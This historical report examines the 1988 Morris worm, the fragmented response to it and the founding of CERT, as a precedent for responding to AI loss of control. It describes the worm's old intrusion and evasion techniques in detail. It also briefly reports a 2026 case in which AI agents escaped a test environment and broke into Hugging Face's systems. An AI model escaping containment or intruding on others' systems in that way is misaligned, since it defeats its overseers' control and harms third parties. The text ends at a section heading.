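# The 1988 Morris worm, the founding of CERT, and what they suggest about responding to a first AI loss of control

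## The Internet of 1988 and who answered for its security

The Morris worm was a program that began copying itself between computers on the Internet on the evening of 2 November 1988, slowing thousands of them until they were unusable. No government body was responsible for responding, so programmers at universities and laboratories analyzed the worm and removed it from most sites within about two days. In mid-November, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) set up a Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University to coordinate responses to future incidents.

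Interest in the case revived in the summer of 2026, when AI agents (AI models that act over many steps through tools such as a browser or a command line) got out of a test environment at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, asked why nobody was charging OpenAI with a computer crime, and how the case differed from the Morris worm, "also an experiment that escaped the lab". Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency (NSA), called it the "most consequential hack" since the worm. His remark appears in the Foundation for American Innovation's commentary *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), which treats the worm as an accident that did relatively little harm, noting that it was domestic, that investigators could work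 out the motive, and that institutions used the warning to prepare for deliberate attacks. People who cite 1988 in discussions of AI loss of control often hope that the first incident will likewise do limited harm and be followed by the founding of a response organization. They have few other models to draw on. Gruetzemacher (2026) writes that there is extensive work on preventing an AI system from escaping control and very little on what to do once one has.

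### Loss of control, worms, viruses and patches

AI loss of control has no agreed definition. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, defines it as a situation in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and possibly catastrophic results. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, defines it as an AI system straying so far from its authorised constraints that its operator can no longer prevent, contain or reverse the outcome. An agent that did grave harm before somebody switched it off could meet RAND's definition, but it would not meet the Institute's if the operator could undo the damage. This report uses the Institute's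 definition because it is more useful for a comparison with 1988, since an emergency team's job is to stop, contain and reverse harm.

Whether the first loss-of-control incident has already happened depends on the definition. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) places the summer's breaches at Level 2 on a scale from 0 to 5. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, and corrective measures stop working only at Level 5. A US Senate bill of September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, sets a much lower bar. As Tkeshelashvili and colleagues summarize it, a system that operates beyond its intended scope is already in a "loss-of-control scenario". Agents that left a test environment to enter another company's servers would seem to meet that definition. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also distinguish losing control *of*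 an AI, which bypasses its safeguards, from losing control *to* AI, where people gradually hand over their decisions. Only the first resembles a worm, and it is hard to see what an emergency team would do about the second.

A patch is a change to a program that fixes a known flaw. A worm is a program that copies itself across a network without human help, whereas a virus, in the narrow sense, needs a person to pass it on, usually without knowing it, for instance on a diskette. Many documents of 1988 call the Morris worm a virus. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, knew the difference but used "virus" because it was the popular term. Its 1989 report on the incident, *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management*, is the fullest official description of the network that the worm struck.

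### Over 500 networks and no lead agency

GAO's auditors, who did most of their work between November 1988 and March 1989, described an Internet of over 500 autonomous networks, up from just over 50 in late 1983. These networks connected over 60,000 hosts, which are computers attached to a network and run by the site that owns them. One network database listed about 200 hosts in 1982 and about 20,000 by early 1987. The Internet protocols, a common set of rules for addressing and routing messages, let a user on any of these networks reach a user on any other. A newsletter of October 1988 estimated that there were over half a million users. They were researchers, including physicists, chemists and astronomers as well as computer scientists, and they used the network mostly for electronic mail.

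Three of the networks matter for what followed. Arpanet, the oldest, began in 1969 as a DARPA experiment in packet switching, which sends messages in small independent pieces over shared lines. Milnet, which the Defense Communications Agency funded and ran, carried the operational military traffic that the Defense Department had split off from Arpanet by 1983. NSFnet was a backbone, a network to which smaller networks attach. The National Science Foundation (NSF) funded it in 1986 to link its six supercomputing centres, and by September 1988 about 290 campus networks were connected to it. Arpanet and Milnet were unclassified, and classified government systems were physically separate from them.

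Five federal agencies operated research networks on the Internet and helped pay for it: DARPA, NSF, the Department of Energy, NASA and the Department of Health and Human Services. A 1987 report by the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy put federal funding at about $50 million. An official at a national technology consortium estimated that universities had put hundreds of millions of dollars into local and regional networks, and the states had added millions more. These figures are rough and may not cover the same years, but they suggest that the federal government was a minority investor in a network it had started, with little control over a campus computer several connections away from anything it owned.

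In the autumn of 1987 representatives of the five agencies formed an informal group, the Federal Research Internet Coordinating Committee (FRICC). GAO reported that its objectives included coordinating network research, sharing resources, cutting operating costs and combining the agencies' requirements for international connections, but did not mention security. No agency or organisation was responsible for managing the Internet as a whole. A DARPA official defended this to the auditors, saying that decentralisation had given the network the flexibility to grow and change. The network's growth is good evidence for that view. It also helps to explain why GAO concluded that the arrangement was no longer adequate, since habits formed among a few hundred hosts now had to serve 60,000.

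### Security as each site's own business

Sites had been responsible for securing their own hosts since early in the Internet's development. According to GAO, the reasoning was that a university or federal agency could best judge how much security its own machines needed. DARPA's main role was to foster research on new technology, not to operate proven technology.

Scherlis (1988), in *Account of the 2 November 1988 internet virus*, a memorandum written at DARPA six days after the worm appeared, explained that highly secure systems relied on physical isolation, cleared staff and demanding engineering. They generally sacrificed functions and performance, and often the ability to work with other systems. Arpanet was both a laboratory for networking experiments and a service researchers relied on, and its users had long accepted extra risk to get functions beyond the state of the art. Accepting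 that risk was reasonable as long as weak security at one site harmed only that site.

In practice, security at a site was the job of a systems manager, who controlled access to the computers, kept track of software versions, repaired flaws and checked for intruders. The manager was typically a researcher who did this part-time, which left less time for research. A site could have many machines (the University of California, Berkeley, had over 2,000 hosts), and GAO heard that some sites did not know who their systems managers were.

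Competence varied just as widely. The National Computer Security Center's *Proceedings of the Virus Post-Mortem Meeting* (1988) record a review that the Center, part of the NSA, held on 8 November. Participants concluded that many system operators had lacked the technical ability to understand that a virus had attacked them. They recalled operators in 1986 who were told that a German hacker had got into their system and refused to believe it. At the Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory, by contrast, a regulation required each host to defend its own connection to the network, and every machine had mechanisms to block improper entry and log all attempts. The worm attacked only one or two of the laboratory's hosts. No Internet-wide rule required weaker sites to meet the Army's standard.

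The "trusted hosts" feature of Unix made this unevenness more dangerous. About three-quarters of the computers on the Internet ran some version of Unix, and the feature let users list other computers that could access their own machine without a password. People who worked on several machines liked it because they did not have to keep typing passwords or remember a different one for each. Some sites discouraged the feature, and others kept it for its convenience. Scherlis pointed out that it worked well if the local network was itself well protected. But an intruder who could pass as a legitimate user on one machine could then enter the machines that trusted it without a password, and the worm spread through local networks in this way. A host was therefore about as secure as the least secure machine on its list, whatever its own manager did.

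Passwords gave weak protection even on machines that required them. GAO cites an earlier study of over 100 password files in which researchers could guess up to 30 percent of the passwords using only the account name and a couple of variations on it.

Sites also depended on their software vendors. Most vendors supplied only object code, the translated form that a computer executes, and kept the source code that a programmer can read and alter. Without the source, even a capable manager had to wait for a patch, and some vendors held repairs back until the next general revision, which could take six to nine months. Officials of one large company told GAO that a single fix could require about 12 different patches for its various machines and versions of Unix, that each had to be screened to avoid opening new holes, and that sending a patch to thousands of users could cost millions of dollars.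 Berkeley, which distributed its own version of Unix, was unusual because it generally provided the source code and sent fixes over the network. But publishing a fix also revealed the hole to intruders, so managers had to install it before someone exploited the hole. Each site was formally responsible for its own security but depended on vendors and other sites for much of what it needed to protect itself.

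### The Computer Security Act and the gap it left

The Computer Security Act of 1987 (Public Law 100-235) divided responsibility for the security of federal computers between the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the NSA. According to GAO, NIST developed standards and guidelines for unclassified federal computer systems, with technical advice from the NSA, and the NSA was responsible for the security of classified information in defence and national security.

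A research network fitted neither half well. It was unclassified, so it fell outside the NSA's responsibility; policy kept classified data off Arpanet except through specially certified interfaces. NIST was the closer fit, but it was responsible only for federal systems, and many of the hosts belonged to universities and companies. Writing standards is also a different job from handling an emergency. The defence agencies could not ignore the Internet as a purely civilian matter either, because Milnet carried military traffic and weapons designers at the Ballistic Research Laboratory were attached to it.

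The participants in the November review wanted a single coordination centre and proposed that NIST and the NSA support it jointly. They added a caveat at the end of their recommendations that everything had to stay within the Act, and that the proposals "clearly fall into both areas". Writing on the day of the review, Scherlis asked for closer working relationships among, at a minimum, the NSA as a user, the National Computer Security Center and NIST each as "a policy and certification organization", DARPA as a developer of technology, the Defense Communications Agency as a network operator, and the military services. He listed no organisation as the emergency responder for the whole network.

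### The false alarm of 13 May 1988

The research community had some practice at handling a security alarm six months before the worm. At about noon Pacific time on Thursday 12 May 1988, a rumour broke that Sun Microsystems' version of Unix contained a "time bomb", hidden code that would go off on Friday the 13th. That afternoon Platt (1988) posted a message, *ALERT*, reporting what two people in Sun's technical support had just told him. They had run extensive experiments on their own machines and found no sign of a bomb, and they did not know where the rumour had started. One of them had already spoken with at least 30 contacts across the country. Platt added that it was already Friday in Australia and Japan, and nobody there had reported anything.

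The date had already been in the news. The New York Times' *Computer Systems Under Siege* (1988) had described a virus in Israel with a time bomb set to erase stored files that Friday. On the day itself, Merritt (1988) falsely announced in *Unix virus strikes Murray Hill* that a devastating virus had hit the Sun workstations at Bell Labs. Kennedy (1988), replying under the same title, congratulated the workstations on their recovery and quoted Merritt's apology for being "careless and irresponsible".

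This is very probably the "13 May 1988 virus hoax" from which, according to Scherlis, DARPA took many of the procedures it followed in November. He did not describe those procedures, and he recorded little about the hoax beyond the "tremendous" defensive activity it caused. But it shaped his later proposal for a national response team, which would serve, among other functions, as a coordination point for rumours of viruses. In May, people had relied on a vendor's support staff and one another's postings for this. The false alarm gave DARPA some practice, but there was still no standing response team when the worm arrived.

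## How the worm worked and what its author was convicted of

The worm could run only on Sun Microsystems' Sun 3 workstations and Digital Equipment's VAX machines, and only under the Berkeley version of Unix or a close relative. Most of the evidence about how it worked comes from programmers who captured copies and translated the machine code back into a readable programming language. *The Internet Worm Program* (Spafford, 1988), a technical report from Purdue University, compared three of these reconstructions and found that they differed only in the most minor details. Seeley (1989) wrote *A Tour of the Worm* at the University of Utah, working from a version of over 3,200 lines. Eichin and Rochlis (1989) wrote *With Microscope and Tweezers* for the team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that had taken the program apart. The three papers largely agree on how the worm spread,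 but they give different weight to the reasons it overloaded the machines it reached.

### Four ways into another computer

Sendmail routed and delivered mail on most Berkeley Unix machines. It ran permanently in the background and accepted connections from any other machine on the network. Its developer had built in a debugging mode that let testers enter a series of commands in place of a recipient's address. The worm needed no password to connect as if to deliver mail, switch on the debugging mode, and send a message with commands in place of the address. Those commands stripped off the message's header and ran the rest as a program.

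Vendors and site administrators often left the debugging mode available because sendmail was hard to configure without it. Eichin and Rochlis report that several people had told Berkeley that one release came with the mode switched on, but it was also on in the next release and in Sun's versions. The attack usually failed at sites that stored incoming messages and processed them every 30 to 90 minutes, as sites with heavy mail traffic often did, because the sending copy of the worm waited only two minutes for an answer.

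Fingerd answered requests from other machines for information about a user, such as a full name or telephone extension. It set aside 512 bytes of memory for each request, but the library routine it used to read the request did not check the request's length. The worm sent 536 bytes. The extra 24 overwrote neighbouring memory, including the record of where the computer should resume work once fingerd had finished. The new value pointed back into the request, where the worm had placed a few machine instructions that opened a command interpreter, a program that carries out whatever commands it receives.

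The fingerd attack succeeded only on VAX machines. Sun's version had the same flaw, but there the overlong request only crashed the program. At Spafford's request, three Purdue graduate students wrote a working attack for the Sun 3 in less than three hours. The system administrator at the University of California, Santa Cruz, had noticed the flaw in fingerd in May 1988, after students there had apparently exploited a similar error in a related program. As far as Seeley could tell, nobody logged a report of it at Berkeley.

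To guess passwords, the worm exploited a weakness in Unix, which stored them in scrambled form but in a file that any program on the machine could read. Reversing the scrambling was impractical, but a program could scramble a guess in the same way and compare the results. The worm could therefore test thousands of guesses without trying to log in, which avoided the delay and the security log entry that followed a failed login. For each user it tried no password, then the account name, the account name doubled or reversed, and the user's first and last names. It then tried a built-in list of 432 words and finally the machine's spelling dictionary. Its scrambling routine was nine times faster than Berkeley's standard one, and so much better written than the rest of the worm that Spafford suspected someone else had written it. Spafford (1989), in *The Internet Worm*, reported that simple guessing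 quickly broke over 50 percent of the passwords at some sites.

Once it had a user's password, the worm searched that user's files for the names of other machines where they had accounts, and tried the same password there. It also used the trusted-hosts feature, which required no password. Trust was often mutual, so the machines that a host listed as trusted would probably trust that host in return. The worm read these lists and tried to run its commands on the machines they named, as an authorised user might.

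A patch could close the holes in sendmail and fingerd, because both were programming errors. Guessable passwords and trusted hosts were harder to deal with. Seeley warned that some remedies might do more harm than the weaknesses they addressed, because a user with many passwords to remember was likely to write them down.

The worm first targeted gateways (the machines that join one network to another), then hosts named in the files it had read, and then addresses picked at random. It normally tried the trusted-host route on each target, then fingerd, then sendmail, and stopped at the first success.

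### The first-stage program and the disguises

The worm used each method of entry to deliver a 99-line program, which Eichin and Rochlis call the "grappling hook". It sent the program as source code, and the target computer compiled it. The program then connected back to the computer that had sent it and returned a number it had received as a one-time password. If the number was wrong, the sender closed the connection, perhaps to stop investigators from getting a copy of the worm by posing as a victim.

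If the number was right, the small program fetched three files: the VAX and Sun versions of the main program, and its own source code for use against the next target. The new host tried to build each version until one ran. The host was then infected and began attacking others.

Neither version worked on other makes of computer, and Ohio State University escaped entirely because all its known machines were of other types. The small program could fetch up to 20 files but only ever fetched three. People speculated that the author had planned a larger version, but nobody found one.

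Several measures made the worm hard to notice. It ran under the name "sh", the name of the standard Unix command interpreter, so it didn't stand out in a list of running programs. About every three minutes it started a new process and ended the old one, so no single process appeared to have used much computing time. It read its files into memory and then deleted them from the disk.

The worm also hindered anyone who had noticed it. It encoded the files it held in memory and the text inside its program, and it switched off the feature that saves a copy of a program's memory when the program crashes. Eichin and Rochlis judged that the encoding delayed investigators, but not for very long. One routine appeared designed to make about one copy in 15 send a single byte to a computer at Berkeley, but it contained an error and sent nothing. Seeley and Spafford both thought it might have been a decoy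 to cast suspicion on Berkeley.

The worm that Morris released did harm because so many copies ran at once. It did not delete or alter users' files, leave hidden programs behind, pass on the passwords it guessed, or make special use of an administrator's privileges if it obtained them. Computer experts told GAO that a few changes to the program could have made it destructive.

### Why the check for existing copies failed

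The program had a mechanism to limit the number of copies on each host. Soon after starting, and after a first attempt to infect another machine, a new copy looked for one already running on the same host. If it found one, the two exchanged random numbers to determine which would survive and which would mark itself to quit. If this had worked perfectly, each host would have ended up with a single copy.

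The check for other copies did not work, partly because each new copy had a random one-in-seven chance of skipping it. A copy that skipped the check also took no part in later tosses over which copy would quit, so no other copy could make it stop. Spafford called these copies "immortal". He guessed that the skipping was meant as a precaution against administrators who might run an imitation of the worm, which would answer every new copy and make it quit.

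In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the federal appeals court confirmed this motive but described the rule differently. It said the worm checked whether a computer already had a copy and, if so, did not duplicate itself except every seventh time. The reconstructed code shows that the new copy was already running when it made the check, and that the exception occurred at random with a one-in-seven chance. An ordinary toss could also remove the older copy and leave the newer one. Both descriptions still give the same average number of extra copies.

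The following example is illustrative, with invented rates. Suppose that the worm reaches a host ten times an hour and that one arrival in seven stays for good. After *t* hours the host has gained on average 10*t*/7 permanent copies:

- after ten hours, 100/7, or about 14 copies;
- after a day, 240/7, or about 34 copies;
- after a week, 1,680/7, or 240 copies.

According to the court, Morris was also relying on restarts to limit the number of copies. Shutting a computer down ended the worm on that machine, and this typically happened every week or two. Restarts would have kept the number of copies low if the worm had rarely returned to the same machine, but the court found that Morris had underestimated how often it would. The rate of arrivals also rose, because each extra copy attacked other hosts and new copies inherited no record of which machines were already infected, so they attacked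 the machine they had come from and one another's hosts.

The worm had other faults besides the one-in-seven rule. A copy that lost the toss quit only after trying the obvious passwords for every user and about ten words from its list, and it went on attacking other machines in the meantime. If losing copies in the example above took an hour to finish, about nine of them would be running at any moment in addition to the permanent copies. Eichin and Rochlis also found timing errors. When several copies started within a few seconds of one another, some failed to make contact and became permanent by accident. The same could happen on a heavily loaded machine, where the exchange of numbers took too long, so an overloaded host was less able to get rid of copies.

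Spafford thought in 1989 that the one-in-seven rule was "likely the primary cause" of the overloading. Seeley treated it as one of several causes, and his record of events at Utah supports him. The worm infected the computer science department's central VAX at 8:49 p.m. Pacific time. An average of 0.5 to 2 jobs would normally be running or waiting for the processor at that hour. The average reached 5 after 32 minutes and 16 after 72. After 77 minutes the machine hit its limit of 100 active processes and became unusable. An administrator killed the worms at 10:20, but reinfection pushed the average to 27 within about twenty minutes.

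If the one-in-seven rule alone had produced 100 copies in 77 minutes, the worm would have had to arrive about 700 times, or nine times a minute. Some of the 100 processes were presumably ordinary jobs or attempts to build new copies, so the number of arrivals could have been much smaller. Even so, copies waiting to quit and copies that had failed to make contact seem to have caused a good part of the early overload. The one-in-seven rule mattered more as the hours passed, because the copies it exempted from quitting kept running. A more cautious ratio would have slowed the build-up of copies, but might not have saved the Utah machine that night.

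### Counting the machines and the losses

Many accounts say the worm infected 6,000 computers. *Spreading a Virus*, a press story from the time, treats the number as established, referring to "the 6,000 computers it attacked". There was no official count, partly because no organisation was responsible for making one. GAO traced the figure to a reported MIT estimate that the worm had infected 10 percent of MIT's machines. Somebody then applied that percentage to the whole Internet, which had about 60,000 hosts.

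MIT was a poor sample for estimating how many machines were infected. The worm could infect only two makes of computer, and sites differed greatly in how many of them they had, as Ohio State's escape shows. A Harvard researcher surveyed users over the network and estimated that 1,000 to 3,000 machines were infected, or roughly 2 to 5 percent of the hosts. His sample was also flawed, since it included only people who were connected and chose to answer, but it covered more than one campus. Scherlis's memorandum put the number at more than a thousand by midnight on the first evening, which fits either estimate. "Several thousand" is probably as precise as the evidence allows, and even that may be slightly high.

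The estimates of financial loss are even less reliable. The same Harvard researcher put the total between $100,000 and $10 million. Two government sites gave GAO their own figures, $72,500 for NASA's Ames Research Center and $100,000 for the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, mostly for staff time. Together these come to $172,500, so if they are right, the bottom of the Harvard range is too low. The appeals court gave a range of $200 to more than $53,000 for each installation. Both government figures are above that range, though the court may have considered different sites. There seems to have been no agreement on how to value an hour of a researcher's time or a day without a computer.

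### What Morris intended

The New York Times soon identified the author as Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student in computer science at Cornell University. His father, chief scientist of the National Computer Security Center, had co-written a paper on Unix security, and the worm used the paper's advice about guessable passwords. Officials told Spafford anonymously that they had statements from people Morris had discussed the worm with, records of earlier versions running on Cornell's computers, and copies of the code from his account.

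For months nobody outside the investigation had Morris's own explanation, so observers tried to infer his purpose from the program, which supported only limited conclusions. It contained nothing designed to damage data, which suggested to Spafford that the author did not want to destroy anything. But it also had no means of stopping the spread, and starting it required a complicated command that nobody was likely to type by accident. Spafford objected to people who confidently described the release as a prank or a failed experiment. Some later accounts are just as confident. *The first Internet worm (1988)*, a teaching page from the University of St Andrews, states that Morris "meant no harm".

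According to the appeals court, Morris wanted to demonstrate that security on computer networks was inadequate, and he designed the worm to spread widely while using little computing time and attracting little attention. He released it from a computer at MIT to hide that it came from Cornell. The code, including the coin toss and the disguises, fits this account quite well. But the account leaves unclear how a program that nobody was supposed to notice would have demonstrated anything, and whether Morris had planned a next step.

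Cornell held its own inquiry. The commission's report to the provost, *The Computer Worm* (1989), concluded that Morris had created and released the program, breaking the computer science department's rules on the use of its machines. The commission found that he had not intended to destroy data or interfere with the normal working of the computers, but that someone with his knowledge should have foreseen uncontrolled copying. It said that failing to consider this amounted at least to "reckless disregard" of the probable consequences. It also rejected the view that he had done the network a heroic service by exposing its weaknesses.

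Spafford judged the author slightly less harshly on this point. The code included a mechanism to limit the worm's growth, which suggested to him that the author had misunderstood how it would multiply rather than been indifferent to it. The two judgements are compatible, since a person can try to limit a program's growth and still be reckless in releasing it without testing how it grows.

When Morris saw that the worm was spreading much faster than he had expected, he contacted a friend at Harvard, who posted an anonymous warning with instructions for stopping it. The warning came too late to help most sites. The Cornell commission judged that Morris had made only minimal efforts to halt the worm, and criticised him for not telling anyone in a position of responsibility. He could certainly have told his department, but it is less clear whom he should have called outside Cornell.

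### The prosecution and the appeal

It was unclear whether federal law covered what Morris had done. GAO reported that prosecutors had not indicted anyone by 23 March 1989, and that the federal government had never prosecuted anyone over a virus or worm. The closest statute was the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. Section 1030(a)(5) made it a crime to intentionally access a "federal interest computer" without authorisation and thereby damage information or prevent authorised use, if this caused losses of at least $1,000 in a year. Federal interest computers included machines used by the government and any computer in an offence that involved machines in more than one state.

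The Act did not define "access", "information" or "prevents the authorized use". GAO thought a program that arrived by electronic mail might not count as unauthorised access, because mail was a permitted way of sending something to another computer. It also thought a program that only slowed a machine down might not count as preventing its use.

Other federal laws fitted the case less well. The Wire Fraud Act was aimed at schemes to obtain something of value. The Credit Card Fraud Act might have covered the guessed passwords, but Congress had written it with financial abuses in mind. A trial would also be awkward, because judges and jurors would need to follow highly technical evidence and victims might have to open confidential records to the defence. In a virus-type case in Texas around that time, the defendant obtained access to the victim company's backup tapes for a weekend, although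 the company kept physical control of them.

Two bills introduced in the House of Representatives in 1989 were meant to remove the uncertainty. The Computer Virus Eradication Act would have made it a crime to put commands into a program knowing that they might cause loss, expense or risk to users' health or welfare, or to pass such a program to someone unaware of this. The Computer Protection Act would have prohibited knowing and wilful sabotage of computer hardware or software. Both would have let victims sue. Neither became law, and the government prosecuted Morris under the 1986 Act as it stood.

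A federal grand jury indicted Morris in July 1989, and in January 1990 a jury in Syracuse, New York, convicted him under section 1030(a)(5). The judge sentenced him to three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050, plus the cost of his supervision. Estimates of the total losses varied widely, but this made little difference to his guilt because the statute required only $1,000 in losses.

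Morris appealed on two grounds. He first argued that "intentionally" applied to the whole offence, so the government had to prove he meant to prevent others from using their computers and to cause a loss. The Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit found the wording ambiguous and looked at how Congress had changed it. The 1984 version of the law used "knowingly" twice, once for the access and once for the damage. In 1986 Congress replaced the first "knowingly" with "intentionally" and dropped the second. The court concluded that the government had to prove intent to gain access without authorisation, but not intent to cause damage.

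He also argued that he had permission to use computers at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley that were connected to the network, so he had at most exceeded his authorisation, which the provision did not cover. The court answered that he had not used sendmail or finger for anything related to their intended function. He had used flaws in them to get into computers where he had no account, and the worm had guessed other people's passwords. This largely resolved GAO's doubt about mail. GAO's other doubt, about programs that merely slow a machine, mattered little here because many machines had stopped working altogether. The court upheld the conviction in March 1991, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

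The court's reading of intent made Morris easy to convict, because nobody could seriously dispute that he had written a program to enter other people's computers. That reading would be harder to apply to a company whose AI agents broke into another company's servers without anyone intending it, which partly answers Schneier's question about why OpenAI was not charged. Congress has rewritten the provision since 1991, but this factual difference between the two cases remains.

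## Two days of response with nobody in charge

Cornell's mail logs contained traces of the worm two weeks before anyone noticed it. Gene Myers of the National Computer Security Center examined the logs afterwards and, according to Eichin and Rochlis, found tests of the sendmail attack from 19 to 28 October, and more on the 29th. The program ran on one Cornell machine just before 5:02 p.m. Eastern time on Wednesday 2 November and infected another about two minutes later. This was probably a last test, since Morris released the worm from MIT, where *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) puts the first infection at about 6 p.m.

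### From the first reports to Friday evening

Sites outside Cornell began reporting trouble at about 9 p.m. At Berkeley, Mike Karels and Phil Lapsley noticed an unusual load on a gateway machine soon after 10. By 11:40 the group there knew the worm was using sendmail and the trusted-hosts feature, and began shutting down other network services as a precaution.

Other people misread the signs. Staff at MIT's Media Lab thought the worm was one of their own programs running out of control. They killed its processes and went out for dinner before realizing that it was arriving by email. At about 4 a.m., Richard Basch of MIT's Project Athena saw an odd error message from a development machine and ignored it because he had coursework to finish.

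Peter Yee sent the first public alert, *Internet VIRUS alert* (Yee, 1988), to a mailing list of network specialists. His message, signed with a NASA address and a Berkeley telephone number, listed Berkeley, the University of California at San Diego, Livermore, Stanford and NASA's Ames Research Center as sites the worm had hit. He warned that deleting the worm's files was not enough, because it would come back in the next wave of attacks. The only remedy he could offer was to turn off mail and four other network services, including finger.

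Keith Bostic at Berkeley sent out the first fix just before 6 a.m. on Thursday. File dates in his message suggest that the change to sendmail's source code was ready by 4:21, and that he spent part of the time before sending it on instructions for sites without the source. Sites with the source could remove the debugging command and recompile. The others had to find the word "debug" in the compiled program and overwrite it. Bostic also advised everyone to kill any suspicious processes and to rename the compiler and linker, which the worm needed to build itself on a new machine.

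The sendmail change closed only one of the worm's routes. Livermore installed it on a VAX and reconnected the machine as a test, and by 6:30 a.m. it was clear that the change did not prevent reinfection. At 11:30 the Defense Communications Agency blocked the mail bridges, the gateways that carried traffic between Arpanet and Milnet.

Fixing fingerd took most of Thursday, although Edward Wang at Berkeley worked out the worm's attack on it at about 8 a.m. He mailed his explanation to the systems group, where nobody read it for more than 12 hours. At about 6 p.m., Ron Hoffmann at MIT saw the worm running under a user name that only the finger service used, and his colleague Bill Sommerfeld then found the flaw in the source code. Two people at Purdue found it at about the same time, but a mailer error kept their explanation from leaving the university. A description from the University of Rochester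 got out at about 7:30 p.m. Bostic posted a corrected fingerd that night, but it was corrupted in transit, and many sites had no usable copy until Friday. He posted his final set of patches just after 5 p.m. that day.

The worm was "pretty much eliminated" by 6 p.m. on Friday, according to the National Computer Security Center's chronology, which staff compiled from presentations at its review. GAO also reported that most sites were rid of it by Friday evening. But it was still circulating, and the Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory caught a copy on a specially protected machine half an hour after midnight.

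The surviving accounts disagree about several of these times. The table gives all times as Eastern.

| Event | Times given | Most likely |
|---|---|---|
| Berkeley notices the worm | 10:00 p.m. Wednesday (National Computer Security Center); shortly after 10:04 (Spafford); hit at 11:00 (Eichin and Rochlis) | Soon after 10 p.m. |
| Yee's alert | 11:28 p.m. Wednesday (National Computer Security Center); 2:28 a.m. Thursday (Eichin and Rochlis); 2:38 a.m. (Spafford) | 2:28 a.m. Thursday |
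| First sendmail fix | 5:54 a.m. Thursday (Spafford); 5:58 (Eichin and Rochlis); 6:00 (National Computer Security Center) | Just before 6 a.m. |
| Fingerd fix | 7:19 p.m. Thursday (Spafford); 10:18 p.m. (Eichin and Rochlis); midnight (National Computer Security Center) | 10:18 p.m. Thursday |

Two of the gaps are almost exactly three hours, the difference between Pacific and Eastern time, so somebody probably copied a Californian time without converting it. For the alert this is close to certain. The archived copy of Yee's message is timestamped the equivalent of 2:28 a.m. Eastern, which was 11:28 p.m. in California. The message also lists Livermore among the victims, and according to the Center's chronology the worm first attacked Livermore at 1:05 a.m. With the time corrected, more than five hours passed between the first reports and the first public alert, not two and a half.

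### The warning from Harvard

At 3:34 a.m., an hour after Yee's alert, Andy Sudduth of Harvard, the friend Morris had telephoned, sent the same mailing list an anonymous message saying there might be a virus loose on the Internet. He connected from a terminal server at Harvard directly to the mail program of a computer at Brown University and typed the message by hand, under an invented address. The last line still contained stray characters from a failed attempt to delete a typo.

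Sudduth advised sites to stop running fingerd, or to repair it so that a long request could not overwrite memory. He also advised them to make sure that sendmail had no debugging command and to turn off the service that ran commands for remote users who supplied a password. He ended, "Hope this helps, but more, I hope it is a hoax." His message pointed to the fingerd flaw more than four hours before Wang found it and almost 19 hours before Bostic posted a repair.

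Hardly anyone saw the message in time. It reached relay.cs.net, a mail gateway between Brown and the computer that ran the list, at 3:47 a.m. and stopped there. Seeley explains that the gateway was shut down to combat the worm. Spafford cites more generally the load on the network and its machines.

Going by the timestamps that each computer added to the message, which Eichin and Rochlis print, the warning took a little over 50 hours to reach MIT. It entered the computer at Brown at 3:34 a.m. on Thursday and arrived at MIT at 5:59 a.m. on Saturday. The Center's chronology and Eichin and Rochlis both put the delay at 26 hours, which Eichin and Rochlis divide into 20 hours at the gateway and six more on the way to MIT. But the gateway passed the message on late on Friday night, Pacific time, and the 20-hour figure seems to come from reading that timestamp as Thursday's. The longer delay fits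 Seeley's "almost two days" and the MIT group's recollection that they first saw the warning when they caught up on their mail on Saturday afternoon. Sudduth admitted that day that he had written it.

It is hard to say how much the message would have helped if it had arrived promptly. Recipients had little reason to trust an anonymous message from an invented address, but anyone with the source code of fingerd could have checked its claim, as Sommerfeld did on Thursday evening. Prompt delivery would probably have saved the experts much of a day, but it would have helped sites without experts less.

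### Nobody knew whom to tell

Sudduth's choice of a mailing list was reasonable, since no organization had the job of receiving such a report. According to a Defense Communications Agency account that GAO used, various sites detected the worm, but users did not know whom to tell or how. There were no plans or procedures for this kind of emergency, so people improvised with telephones and fax machines. The agency also reported that users, network operators and vendors were confused about who was responsible for protecting the networks.

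People called whoever they happened to know. Clifford Stoll, an astronomer and computer expert at Harvard, alerted the operations centres of Milnet and Arpanet at 5 a.m. and the National Computer Security Center at 6:45. Someone at the University of Pittsburgh called the Milnet centre at 5:15. By then the worm had been inside the Ballistic Research Laboratory, which was on Milnet, for more than five hours. The staff who monitored the two networks had not spotted the attack because its traffic looked like ordinary activity, and it was not unusual for several hosts to go down at once. They said they took calls about problems seriously, but nobody had called.

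News moved no faster inside the Energy Department. Livermore notified headquarters at 5:30 a.m., but headquarters did not notify Los Alamos, which housed the department's Center for Computer Security, until 9:00. According to *Spreading a Virus*, the worm had targeted Los Alamos before midnight. If that is right, the department's security specialists learned of the attack at least nine hours after it had reached their own site.

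At Purdue, Spafford found the machines overloaded at 7:30 a.m. and assumed a recurring hardware fault was the cause. He could not read his mail, which included Bostic's warning, until 8:18. He then forwarded the warning to a newsgroup, a mailing list and over 30 administrators, most of whom had not yet heard of the worm. Researchers at Harvard were frustrated that they could not coordinate with other sites facing the same problem. The worm reinfected their machines five hours after the first attack, and the researchers spent the rest of Thursday trying to remove it and answering the press.

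The few people who understood the worm also had to answer questions about it. Yee's alert gave one Berkeley phone number, and two MIT graduate students tried it several times before they reached Lapsley, who was working on the fixes. A growing crowd of people who wanted to know what was going on was slowing the students down too. A reporting centre could have taken these calls, though it would not have analyzed the worm any faster.

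### Cut off from the fixes

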